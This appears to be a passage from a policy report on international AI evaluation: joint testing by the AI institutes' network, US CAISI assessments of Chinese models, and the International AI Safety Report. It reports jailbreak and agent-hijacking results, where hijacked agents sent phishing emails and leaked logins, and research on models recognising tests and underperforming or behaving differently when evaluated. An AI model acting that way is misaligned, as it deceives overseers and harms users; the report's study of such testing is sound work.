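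The schedule probably contributed to some of the gaps. The Korea AI Safety Institute had said the exercise would run from April to July and end with a machine-learning conference. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the Network published the results to accompany its meeting in Vancouver. Seah and colleagues write that the hacking team had time for only two alternative prompts and two tool changes, and that it ran the broadest automated check of transcripts on only one of the two benchmarks.

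### Lessons without verdicts

All three reports focused mainly on method. The Paris report warned readers not to take its results as a sign that any system was unsafe or "appropriate for release". The evidence supports that caution. A 2-point lead on the Vancouver fraud and leak tasks meant passing about three more tasks, and the institutes ran the tests only once in each language.

There was also a diplomatic reason to leave the scores out of the summit version, although the reports don't give it. Members were testing models made by one another's companies. Llama and Gemma come from the American companies Meta and Google, and Mistral Large comes from a French one. A joint verdict on Mistral Large would have meant nine other members judging a French product at a summit in Paris. Nothing in the published reports suggests that France asked for the scores to be left out, but omitting them avoided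 any argument over them.

The objection to this caution is that it leaves ministers with very little. The finding that "small methodological differences can have a large impact" is true and useful to testers, but it doesn't help a health ministry decide whether to let an agent handle patients' emails. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the institutes gave up salience in their reports to protect credibility and legitimacy.

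The reports could have named the models without giving verdicts, as the pilot did. It named Llama and printed each institute's score, including Singapore's mistake, which embarrassed Singapore more than the results embarrassed Meta. The second full report named both models but didn't identify which was A and which was B. Anyone with enough computing power could have found out by rerunning the test, since both models were open and the prompts were public. The third exercise didn't name the models at all. The small samples justify withholding a ranking, but they don't explain why the agent that followed instructions to commit fraud is unnamed.

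It is hard to say whether the caution preserved the cooperation. According to the Korean slides, the Network's chair was undecided from the Paris summit until July 2025, and the US did not take part in the third exercise. The US then hosted the Network's next meeting, in December. A public quarrel over scores might have made it harder for the US to return, but the change of administration in Washington is a simpler explanation for its absence.

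### Who ran the tests

Institutes listed as participants could have very different roles. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, reviewed the published record of all ten members in the three exercises. They distinguished the power to decide what a test measures from control over the computers and model access needed to run it, and found that the lead institutes had both in every exercise.

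Kenya's role grew between the second exercise, when its staff graded and analysed the Kiswahili answers, and the third, when they also wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. These tasks added risks that mattered in Kenya, but Singapore ran them and scored them with its own instruments. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Because Canada is a wealthy country, national income alone does not explain the division of labour. Adan and colleagues worked from documents, so they could not tell whether either country had wanted a larger role.

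The division matters for quality as well as fairness. In the third exercise, the machine graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Speakers of these languages were best placed to notice the errors, but Kenya had little control over the grading instruments, and India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, is not a member of the network. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test.

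### From safety to measurement

At a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the members dropped both "safety" and "institutes" from the Network's name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on science and linked it to public trust and the adoption of AI. The new name fits the three exercises better, since none of them aimed to establish whether a model was safe.

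In mid-February 2026, days before the New Delhi summit, members published what they had agreed. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points:

- Set a clear objective before testing.
- Explain the methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- Decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
- Check the quality of the design and the results.
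- Report each evaluation separately.
- Write headline findings that non-specialists can understand.
- Include estimates of uncertainty, and make tests realistic.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

The second point is awkward for the Network, which withheld the names of the Vancouver models. The third addresses the SQuAD2.0 problem with a request that testers state which kind of performance they mean.

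The members left five questions open. Four were what testers with limited money should do first, how much they should disclose, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system and not only the model inside it. The fifth was whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", an account of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm. This may be the most important of the five for a diplomat, who without such an account can't tell what a score of 68% on a hacking benchmark implies about real harm.

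### One consensus, two introductions

The UK introduced the list as a way to "build trust and support confident adoption" of a technology that crosses borders. It pointed to its role as coordinator and promised more detailed guidance later in the year.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, published the American introduction. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It adds that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in further talks, including those in New Delhi. NIST called the consensus preliminary and said it reflected much of CAISI's own work, such as a draft guide to automated testing. NIST's headline limited the agreement to automated evaluations,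 whereas the UK's referred to AI evaluations in general.

Each government presented itself in a leading role. NIST mentioned that CAISI had hosted the San Diego meeting but not that the UK was now coordinator. The UK mentioned its new role as coordinator but left out that CAISI had hosted the meeting. NIST also credited CAISI, rather than its predecessor, with founding the Network.

The eight points are no less sound because of the statement about US interests. An error margin gives no country an advantage, and other members presumably have interests too, even if they don't announce them. But a government outside the Network may look first at who wrote the rules, as the international relations scholars summarised by Clark and colleagues would predict. If it reads on the American page that the rules are meant to serve the United States, it will have a reason to distrust later results, including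 CAISI's tests of Chinese models, even if the testers follow every rule.

### The rulebook of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The document is for third-party organisations that test models for businesses and governments. It builds mainly on NIST's draft guide and recommends software from the UK and Singapore, so much of the guidance comes from the three countries that led the pilot.

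Several of its rules deal with problems from the joint exercises. Testers should grade all models' answers by the same criteria. They may vary the prompts to get each model's best performance, but should record what they changed and why. They should check a machine grader against human judgements on a representative sample. They should also compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences, which might have caught Singapore's parsing error.

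Another rule bars testers from refining a prompt on the questions used for the final score. The guide suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for refining the prompt, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported result, with nobody looking at these beforehand. On a 200-question benchmark, the final score might then come from only 40 to 60 questions. With 50 questions and a score of 70%, the 95% margin is about 13 points either way, compared with 6 points for all 200. The resulting score is fairer but less precise, so the guide allows a smaller share for refinement when the benchmark is large.

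The guide also recommends preregistration, which UK AISI had described in October 2024.

The guide does not cover tests of safeguards or agents, the main subjects of the second and third exercises, although it says that much of its advice also applies to agents. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so members have agreed in some detail on how to produce them but not on what a government should conclude from them.

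Some members have written separately about the open questions, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises their papers. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. Canada argued for maximum transparency, with exceptions for details such as jailbreak methods and data on biological or chemical weapons. France advised testers with limited resources to start from the decision their work will inform and ask which results would change it. If the network followed this advice, it would begin a joint exercise by asking what a summit delegation needed to know.

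### No fourth exercise so far

In November 2026, Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise by the Network after Vancouver. Pairs of members have continued to test models together, as the UK and US did with the Chinese model Kimi K3. In June 2026, the Singaporean and Korean institutes published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, which followed up a problem from the third exercise by testing whether agents leak sensitive information during 12 routine tasks such as employee onboarding.

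Two institutes can agree on prompts and grading faster than ten, and they don't have to wait for a meeting of the whole Network. But the Kenyan government gives less weight to a result from the UK and US institutes than to one that Kenyan testers helped produce, especially when the model comes from a country outside the Network. After Seoul, the members said they planned to agree on further best practices, particularly for agents.

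## US government tests of Chinese AI models

The Network avoided judging its members' models, but CAISI, its American member, publishes judgments of models from China, which is not a member. Since September 2025, CAISI has tested models from three Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. All are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them independently.

### Who set the question

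Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists among its duties identifying AI capabilities that could threaten national security, evaluating the adoption of foreign AI systems and assessing the state of international competition. CAISI also had to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of AI standards. President Trump's AI Action Plan then directed it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, so the White House had chosen the subject before CAISI designed the tests.

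The US government has good reasons to test Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, often in ways that are hard to track. A developer can't recall such a model once people have downloaded it. Developers' own reports also have gaps. Z.ai, for example, published no results on safeguards for GLM-5.2. But CAISI has to promote American AI as well as measure its rivals, so readers have reason to look closely at how it chose each comparison.

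| Published | Chinese models | What CAISI tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Capability, cost, security, political content | Behind the best US models on almost every benchmark |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability, political content | Best Chinese model so far, heavily censored in Chinese |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost | About eight months behind, but usually cheaper |
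| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Capability, security, safeguards | Probably the best open-weight model at its release |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Hacking | Far below the best US models |

### DeepSeek against four American models

CAISI used 19 benchmarks to compare the three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reported the widest capability gap in hacking and software engineering, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1.

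The gap was larger on security. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than those built on the US models to follow planted instructions, an attack known as agent hijacking. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over login details. The press release gave the ratio but not the underlying rates, which a company would want to know before deploying an agent. A twelvefold difference could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

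The capability result depends heavily on which American model is used for comparison. In December 2025 CAISI published scores on eight of the capability benchmarks. GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight, for example by 73.5% to 40.0% on the hacking benchmark Cybench. But V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the only open-weight American model in the comparison, on six of the eight (the two exceptions were hacking tests). A business that wants to run a model on its own servers can't download GPT-5, so gpt-oss is the more relevant comparison for it.

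NIST stated in a heading that DeepSeek models cost more to use than "comparable U.S. models", but it based this on a single American model, which cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5-mini.

Lutnick's statement in the press release went well beyond these measurements. He said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that this showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested models from one Chinese company, so its results don't show whether relying on a French model, for example, is dangerous. This is politicization, and readers could spot it because the figures were on the same page.

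The next four announcements were more restrained, with neutral titles and no quotation from the Secretary. The one on GLM-5.2 opened with a compliment.

### Whose narratives

CAISI also counted how often each model repeated what CAISI judged to be inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the US reference models. Of CAISI's measurements, this one depends most on the tester's judgement, because someone has to write the questions and decide which answers count as a party narrative. CAISI tested only for Chinese party narratives, so this measurement couldn't have detected a bias towards the US government's positions.

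MeriTalk (2025) noted that the American models did not include xAI's Grok, which had been known to generate misinformation and hateful language. Adding Grok might have raised the American figure, but not necessarily on questions about China.

CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7% in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic. Propaganda is therefore much less of a concern for an American company using the model in English than the 2025 press release might suggest. CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not cover political content.

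### Eight months behind, or two

CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. To get there, it treated models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI fitted these values to the test results and converted ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time.

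CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, but on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was roughly level with models only two months old. The disagreement was mostly about which tests should count. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and V4 Pro was within 3 points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics benchmarks. It was much further behind on PortBench, a private software test (44% against 78%), and on a set of hacking challenges (an estimated 32% against 71%).

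CAISI has the stronger argument, because it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results and DeepSeek couldn't have trained its model on PortBench. But the single figure of eight months depends on CAISI's decision to weight hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning equally.

The same evaluation reversed the 2025 finding on cost. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This time CAISI explained how it chose the American model. It excluded models that performed much worse or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI's willingness to publish a result that favors a Chinese model is good evidence that it reports what it finds.

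### Safeguards off, safeguards on

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported more favorable results for a Chinese developer. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on the model, and it refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and it never refused to help build a working software exploit when the request had no openly malicious purpose.

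For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the leading American models with their system-level safeguards, such as filters around the model, switched off. For the safeguard tests, it used versions with them switched on. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers both times, without any filters that Z.ai may add to its online service. Both choices about the American models are defensible, since the first measures the most a model can do and the second measures what the public can use. But both favour the American side, and a reader who combines the two sets of scores will credit American models with unrestricted capabilities and full safeguards at once, which no product on sale offers. CAISI warned that testing through Z.ai's service might give different results.

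The joint test of Kimi K3 shows how much the comparison model matters. On ExploitBench, a public test of turning software flaws into attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported. UK AISI and CAISI did not name the American models. Fifteen days earlier, in the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI had scored GPT-5.5 at 40.7% and Opus 4.8 at 38.1% on the same benchmark. Against those two, Kimi K3's deficit shrinks from 44 points to between 6 and 9. (GLM-5.2's score rose by about 3 points between the reports, so the two sets of results may not be strictly comparable.)

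Kimi K3, which anyone can download, also completed UK AISI's 32-step simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. "Well behind" fairly summarises the average scores, but this result might matter more to a company with weak defences.

### What outsiders can check

Another laboratory could repeat much of this work because the Chinese models can be downloaded, many of the benchmarks are public, and CAISI published its settings in detail. It could not repeat the tests on PortBench or on CAISI's private hijacking and safeguard questions. Keeping these tests private prevents developers from training on the answers, but outsiders have to trust CAISI's results. They also cannot check the scores of unnamed American models, or of versions with safeguards switched off.

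CAISI's published reports are also lopsided. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. CAISI still published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 the following month. The latest Chinese model on NIST's list is GLM-5.3, released in August, and the list shows no report devoted to an American model since June. CAISI has agreements to test models from five American companies before release, so it presumably knows about faults in those too. A reader in Beijing would therefore have grounds to call the process unfair, even if every published score were accurate.

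The office is now NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release. CAISI took 22 days to complete its work on GLM-5.2. CAISI and UK AISI published on Kimi K3 after seven days, but they estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, with a wider margin of error. A 72-hour deadline would probably produce an even more limited assessment. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, argues for a course between banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. That course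 would require tests that people trust.

### Responses from China

The think tank's proposal reached Chinese readers through Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a translation with a critical preface. The preface says such "security threats" are used to lobby the US government to suppress China. This criticism concerns motive and does not dispute CAISI's scores. The Chinese government does not appear to have responded to the scores directly.

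Three days before the joint test came out, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily published *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (2026). In Moonshot's own results, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Those results and the joint test can both be right, because the joint test covered only hacking.

The companies' behaviour has changed in ways that match CAISI's criticisms. Z.ai reported no hacking scores for GLM-5.2. It published them for GLM-5.3 and withheld the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In October, Moonshot released a model with a deliberately limited ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). Nothing public shows that CAISI's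 tests caused either change.

In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and testing capacity. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the initiative but mentions no Chinese scorecard of American models comparable to CAISI's scorecard of Chinese ones.

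### Distillation and the 2026 talks

The sharpest dispute between the two governments concerns distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. The House Select Committee on the CCP had earlier judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful distillation. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions if Chinese models turned out to involve theft from American companies. Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) quoted Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher, who called this a sign of American anxiety and a "technological hegemony mindset". The newspaper also cited a Reuters report that the two countries planned talks on AI in September.

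There is no documented use of CAISI's test results in US–China talks on AI in 2026. The results could not have settled the dispute over distillation, because they measure what a model can do, and a model trained on Claude's answers might get the same score as one that wasn't. The American companies' own records of who queried their models, and how often, would be better evidence.

Lutnick had warned against Chinese models because they were inferior, but the political case in Washington has since changed. In its November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee worries that the models are good enough to spread. It attributes much of China's apparent progress to extraction from American models, but also finds that price and near-frontier performance are driving adoption and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative. The committee adds that ordinary evaluations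 may miss some of the risks, which would make passing one weak evidence that a Chinese model is safe.

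## The International AI Safety Report, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The International AI Safety Report reviews what companies, academics and government institutes have published about general-purpose AI and aims to state what the evidence supports, whereas CAISI and UK AISI test models themselves. About 30 governments nominate experts to comment on the drafts. China's nominee has been listed since the first draft, but the United States declined to endorse the latest edition.

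### The commission and the people

At the Bletchley summit, 30 countries agreed to develop an independent international report on the risks of frontier AI, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK government's web page for the first full edition. The governments had therefore decided, before anyone chose a writer, that the report would be about risks and mention benefits only in passing.

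The UK, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the work. Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, is one of the best-known researchers to warn that AI could threaten humanity's survival. He appoints the writers and senior advisers. Most of the writers come from universities, think tanks and research groups. Two of the advisers, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, have served since the interim report and disagree sharply about how dangerous advanced AI is likely to be.

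UK AISI provides most of the secretariat, together with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montréal. The secretariat collects comments, coordinates the edits and advises Bengio on making the text suitable for policymakers. UK AISI therefore helps run a review of a field in which it is a leading tester.

### What a government nominee can change

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of principles and procedures from 1 February 2024, gives the report's chair the final decision on its scope, writers and content, "including wording in the final version". Each country that attended Bletchley may nominate one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which advises the chair and meets at least twice per edition. The UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also have nominees.

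Governments have nominated people with very different backgrounds to the panel. The UK government's July 2025 membership list, *International AI Safety Report*, includes Canada's chief science advisor, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a Sony executive for Japan and a lawyer from the US Commerce Department. According to the list, the panel will "share and promote" the findings at home, which would be awkward for a member who disagrees with them.

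Suppose a nominee reads in a draft that dangerous capabilities "could go undetected" before a model's release and finds this too alarming. She can object at a panel meeting, point to a study the writers missed or propose a milder verb. If another member prefers the original, Bengio and the secretariat look for wording both can accept, and if they find none, Bengio decides. The nominee then receives a near-final version. If she still disagrees, she can have her view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

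The rules do not allow her to veto the sentence, choose who rewrites it or hold up publication. The UK government said that practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired its principles, but it left out the IPCC's line-by-line approval.

In practice a nominee may have more influence than this, because Bengio needs governments to keep nominating people and so has a reason to grant modest requests. Outsiders can't tell how often he does, because the procedures don't require anyone to publish the panel's comments or his replies.

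In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), Pouget, Dennis and colleagues objected that the UK had set these procedures unilaterally and that the few dozen countries involved were mostly rich. The UK government says that Bengio and the panel agreed the procedures. Both could be true if the UK wrote the rules and the panel accepted them afterwards. One of the critics, Kwan Yee Ng, was also in the report's writing group. The critics acknowledged that giving policymakers a larger role in drafting could slow the work and dilute the science.

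The procedures formally covered only the interim report and the first full edition, and the UK was supposed to review them before any later edition. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the page that hosts them, records one change up to July 2025, to the list of panel members.

### Five publications

| Edition | Published | Next summit | Countries with a nominee | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
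| Interim | 17 May 2024 | Seoul, 4 days later | 30 | General-purpose AI and its risks |
| First | 29 January 2025 | Paris, 12 days later | 30 | The same, with more on open-weight models |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | New Delhi, 4 months later | 30 | New capabilities and what they mean for risk |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | New Delhi, 3 months later | 30 | Safeguards and risk management |
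| Second | 3 February 2026 | New Delhi, the same month | 29 | "Emerging risks" |

### The interim report and the Irish objection

The UK government published the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, six months after commissioning it. Bengio (2024) called it the product of "extremely rapid collaboration" among 75 experts. Its first listed reference is a preprint from May 2024, so the writers were still adding sources in the month of publication.

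In a closing note, Bengio wrote that the short deadline had left many important issues "unaddressed or only covered briefly", such as AI's effect on the environment and the "AI divide" between countries that benefit from the technology and those that do not. He had excluded input from companies to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan's nominee on the panel worked for Sony. The writers still cited research by AI companies and marked those references with an asterisk.

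The experts disagreed widely about how fast AI would advance, and the summary presented that disagreement honestly to ministers. Some thought a slowdown "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely.

The appendix records only one panel member's disagreement. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, thought the report's general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the report described the future as undecided, but feared that its language would make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and so lead policymakers to take the report less seriously. In a second note he asked for later editions to cover AI's effects on education, democracy and the supply of information. He also called the lack of human rights assessments a significant omission.

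The complaint about tone was partly about what the report was commissioned to cover, because a report on AI risks is bound to read more darkly than one on AI in general. But Seoighe reasonably worried that the tone would make the report less credible to ministers, in Cash and colleagues' terms, even if every sentence in it was correct.

Seoighe's objection did not change the interim text, but Pouget and colleagues quoted it three months later as evidence of the report's narrow focus. The introduction to the next edition added a sentence saying that AI helps people most of the time, in most applications. That may have been a response to Seoighe, though nothing published confirms it. The contents pages of the two later full editions list no section of differing views.

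### Two models that arrived too late

Writing on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024, 55 days before publication and 67 days before the Paris summit. Between then and publication, OpenAI announced test results for o3, a model it had not yet released, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1.

Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, discussed o3 and R1 in a two-page note of his own. He wrote that o3 outperformed many, but not all, human experts on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. He added that it made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he had thought was out of reach until recently. He took these results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even speed up. He mentioned R1 in only one sentence, as a sign that such models were becoming cheaper to run.

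Bengio added a note telling readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the experts wrote their risk assessments. He placed it before the key findings so that delegates would see it first. Adding the note was sensible, and it was easy because the chair controlled the content. A committee of 30 governments could hardly have agreed on two new pages in a few weeks. But the note did not revise any of the risk assessments, so delegates had to work out for themselves how much o3 changed the sections on hacking or biological weapons. Bengio also admitted that there was no evidence yet of o3's real-world effects.

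The edition was otherwise broader than the interim one, with 96 experts instead of 75 and a new seat on the panel for the OECD. Bengio also reversed his policy on companies and let firms including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu (the Chinese developer now called Z.ai) review the draft. The UK government's page for the edition nevertheless claims that there was "no industry or government influence over the content", though it also credits industry leaders with valuable input. It would be accurate to say that no company or government controlled the content.

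### Two updates between summits

By autumn 2025, Bengio had concluded that one report a year was too slow. PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) announced the first of two shorter updates on 15 October. In the update's foreword, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025) wrote that significant changes in AI could now happen within months, and sometimes weeks.

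The first update covered what had changed since January. Models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July. Three developers had added safeguards to new models, two of them because they couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The second update, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), dealt with safeguards and reported that skilled attackers could still get past them about half the time in ten tries (about 7% per try, if the tries were independent).

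Summit hosts had no say in the date of either update, but the trade-off was a lighter review. The second update credits three outside experts for their comments, while the full edition that followed lists 18 companies and dozens of other organisations and individuals. The panel gave "technical feedback only" on both updates.

On the day of the first update, its chair and lead writers also published an opinion article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl), parts of which were less careful than the update. Both texts put the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, at about 25%. The update compared this with scores under 5% for models from early 2024, a rise over about a year and a half. The article gave the earlier score as about 5% "at the beginning of this year", which made the same rise take less than ten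 months.

### Narrowing to "emerging risks"

The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) said the findings would inform discussions in New Delhi later that month. The edition opened with a planned list of developments since January 2025, and Bengio didn't need another emergency note because the updates were already out.

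The larger change was to the report's scope, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) restricted to "emerging risks", defined as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They acknowledged in a footnote that the previous edition had also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio said they narrowed the scope because rigorous analysis was most useful where uncertainty was highest, and because a narrower report would complement other work, including that of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

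This was close to what Pouget and colleagues had proposed in 2024, a fast, scientist-led report on advanced AI alongside a broader, slower UN process. It also took the report further from what Seoighe had asked for. The UN panel, which Bengio also co-chairs, did not release its preliminary report until 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), so a delegate in New Delhi who wanted a section on bias or privacy had to go back to the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

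The narrower scope was also awkward for India, the host. The 2025 edition had a section on the global divide in AI research and development, one of the subjects Bengio had promised to expand. The 2026 edition's table of contents lists no such section, though the text mentions that AI use is uneven around the world. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, wrote in a foreword that fair access to computing power and data was essential for India and the Global South.

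Ministers can't edit the report, but they can add forewords. Korea's science minister contributed one before the Seoul summit, and France's AI minister co-signed one before the Paris summit. In 2026, the British minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that a shared understanding of AI would "build trust, enable adoption" and lead to prosperity. The report makes no policy recommendations, but a busy reader may remember the minister's case for adopting AI better than the caveats that follow it.

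The report also changed how it presented some results. The October 2025 update reported that models had a 50% success rate on some coding tasks that would take a person over two hours. The February 2026 report used a stricter standard, tasks that models could complete "reliably", and the figure fell to "about half an hour". Models had not become worse, but a delegate who had read only the two summaries could easily have concluded that they had.

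The 2026 edition called it plausible that AI progress would slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. This range is about as wide as the one in the 2024 interim report. But the interim report's summary described which outcomes different groups of experts expected, while the 2026 summary only listed the possibilities.

### One finding in four wordings

A good test result may mean little if the model can tell a test from real use and behaves better during the test. The wording on this problem became firmer over time and differed between the report and its authors' public comments.

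In the conclusion of the May 2024 interim report, Bengio and the other experts wrote that it was hard to evaluate what models could do because researchers could not explain how the models arrived at their outputs.

The highlights of the first update, from October 2025, cited "a small number of studies" in which models had recognised a test and produced misleading answers. Elsewhere in the update, Bengio and colleagues wrote that models "may be able to" detect tests, and that they "can" do so under certain circumstances. They cautioned that the evidence came mainly from laboratories and that its implications for real use were very uncertain. They also cited research which found that models were not yet skilled enough at such deception to cause harm. Asterisks in the update indicate that this research and the example of a model underperforming on purpose each came from an AI company or its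 staff.

In their opinion article that day, Bengio and colleagues wrote more directly that some models "can now identify when they are being evaluated" and adjust their behaviour. They kept the caveat about real-world implications but left out the one about the small number of studies.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the list of key developments that it had become "more common" for models to distinguish tests from real use. This made reliable safety testing before release harder, they wrote, and dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. The item has no caveat about laboratory evidence. Bengio went further when he told the press that the difference in models' behaviour between tests and real use was "not a coincidence" and seriously hampered efforts to estimate risks. He pointed to models' written reasoning, in which researchers had found signs of the difference.

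The firmer wording may well be justified, since researchers, including those at UK AISI, had published more studies in the meantime. But none of the four versions has a probability attached, so a reader cannot tell how much of the change came from new evidence rather than shorter sentences. The October update did give a probability for a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI would "almost certainly" make hacking more effective by 2027, citing the centre's own figure of 95–100%.

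### The missing American name

Saif Khan of the Commerce Department was the US nominee on the panel for the interim and first editions. By July 2025, under the Trump administration, Abby Warren, a lawyer from the same department, had replaced him. The second update, in November, still listed 30 countries on the panel. The February edition listed the other 29 but not the United States.

Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. He reacted mildly in public, saying "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". The officials' reason for declining is unknown, and the Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment.

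The US may have objected to the content, or its refusal may have been part of a wider withdrawal from international commitments, since it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. A wider withdrawal can't fully explain the refusal, because the US was still active in the Network's testing work.

It is also unclear whether the comments made any difference. The US may have secured changes and still refused to sign, but outsiders cannot check because neither side has published the comments.

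The refusal was easy to overlook. Bengio's office announced that the edition was backed by a panel with nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations". That was correct, since there were 29 countries and three organisations. In October, the same office had described the countries and organisations themselves as the backers.

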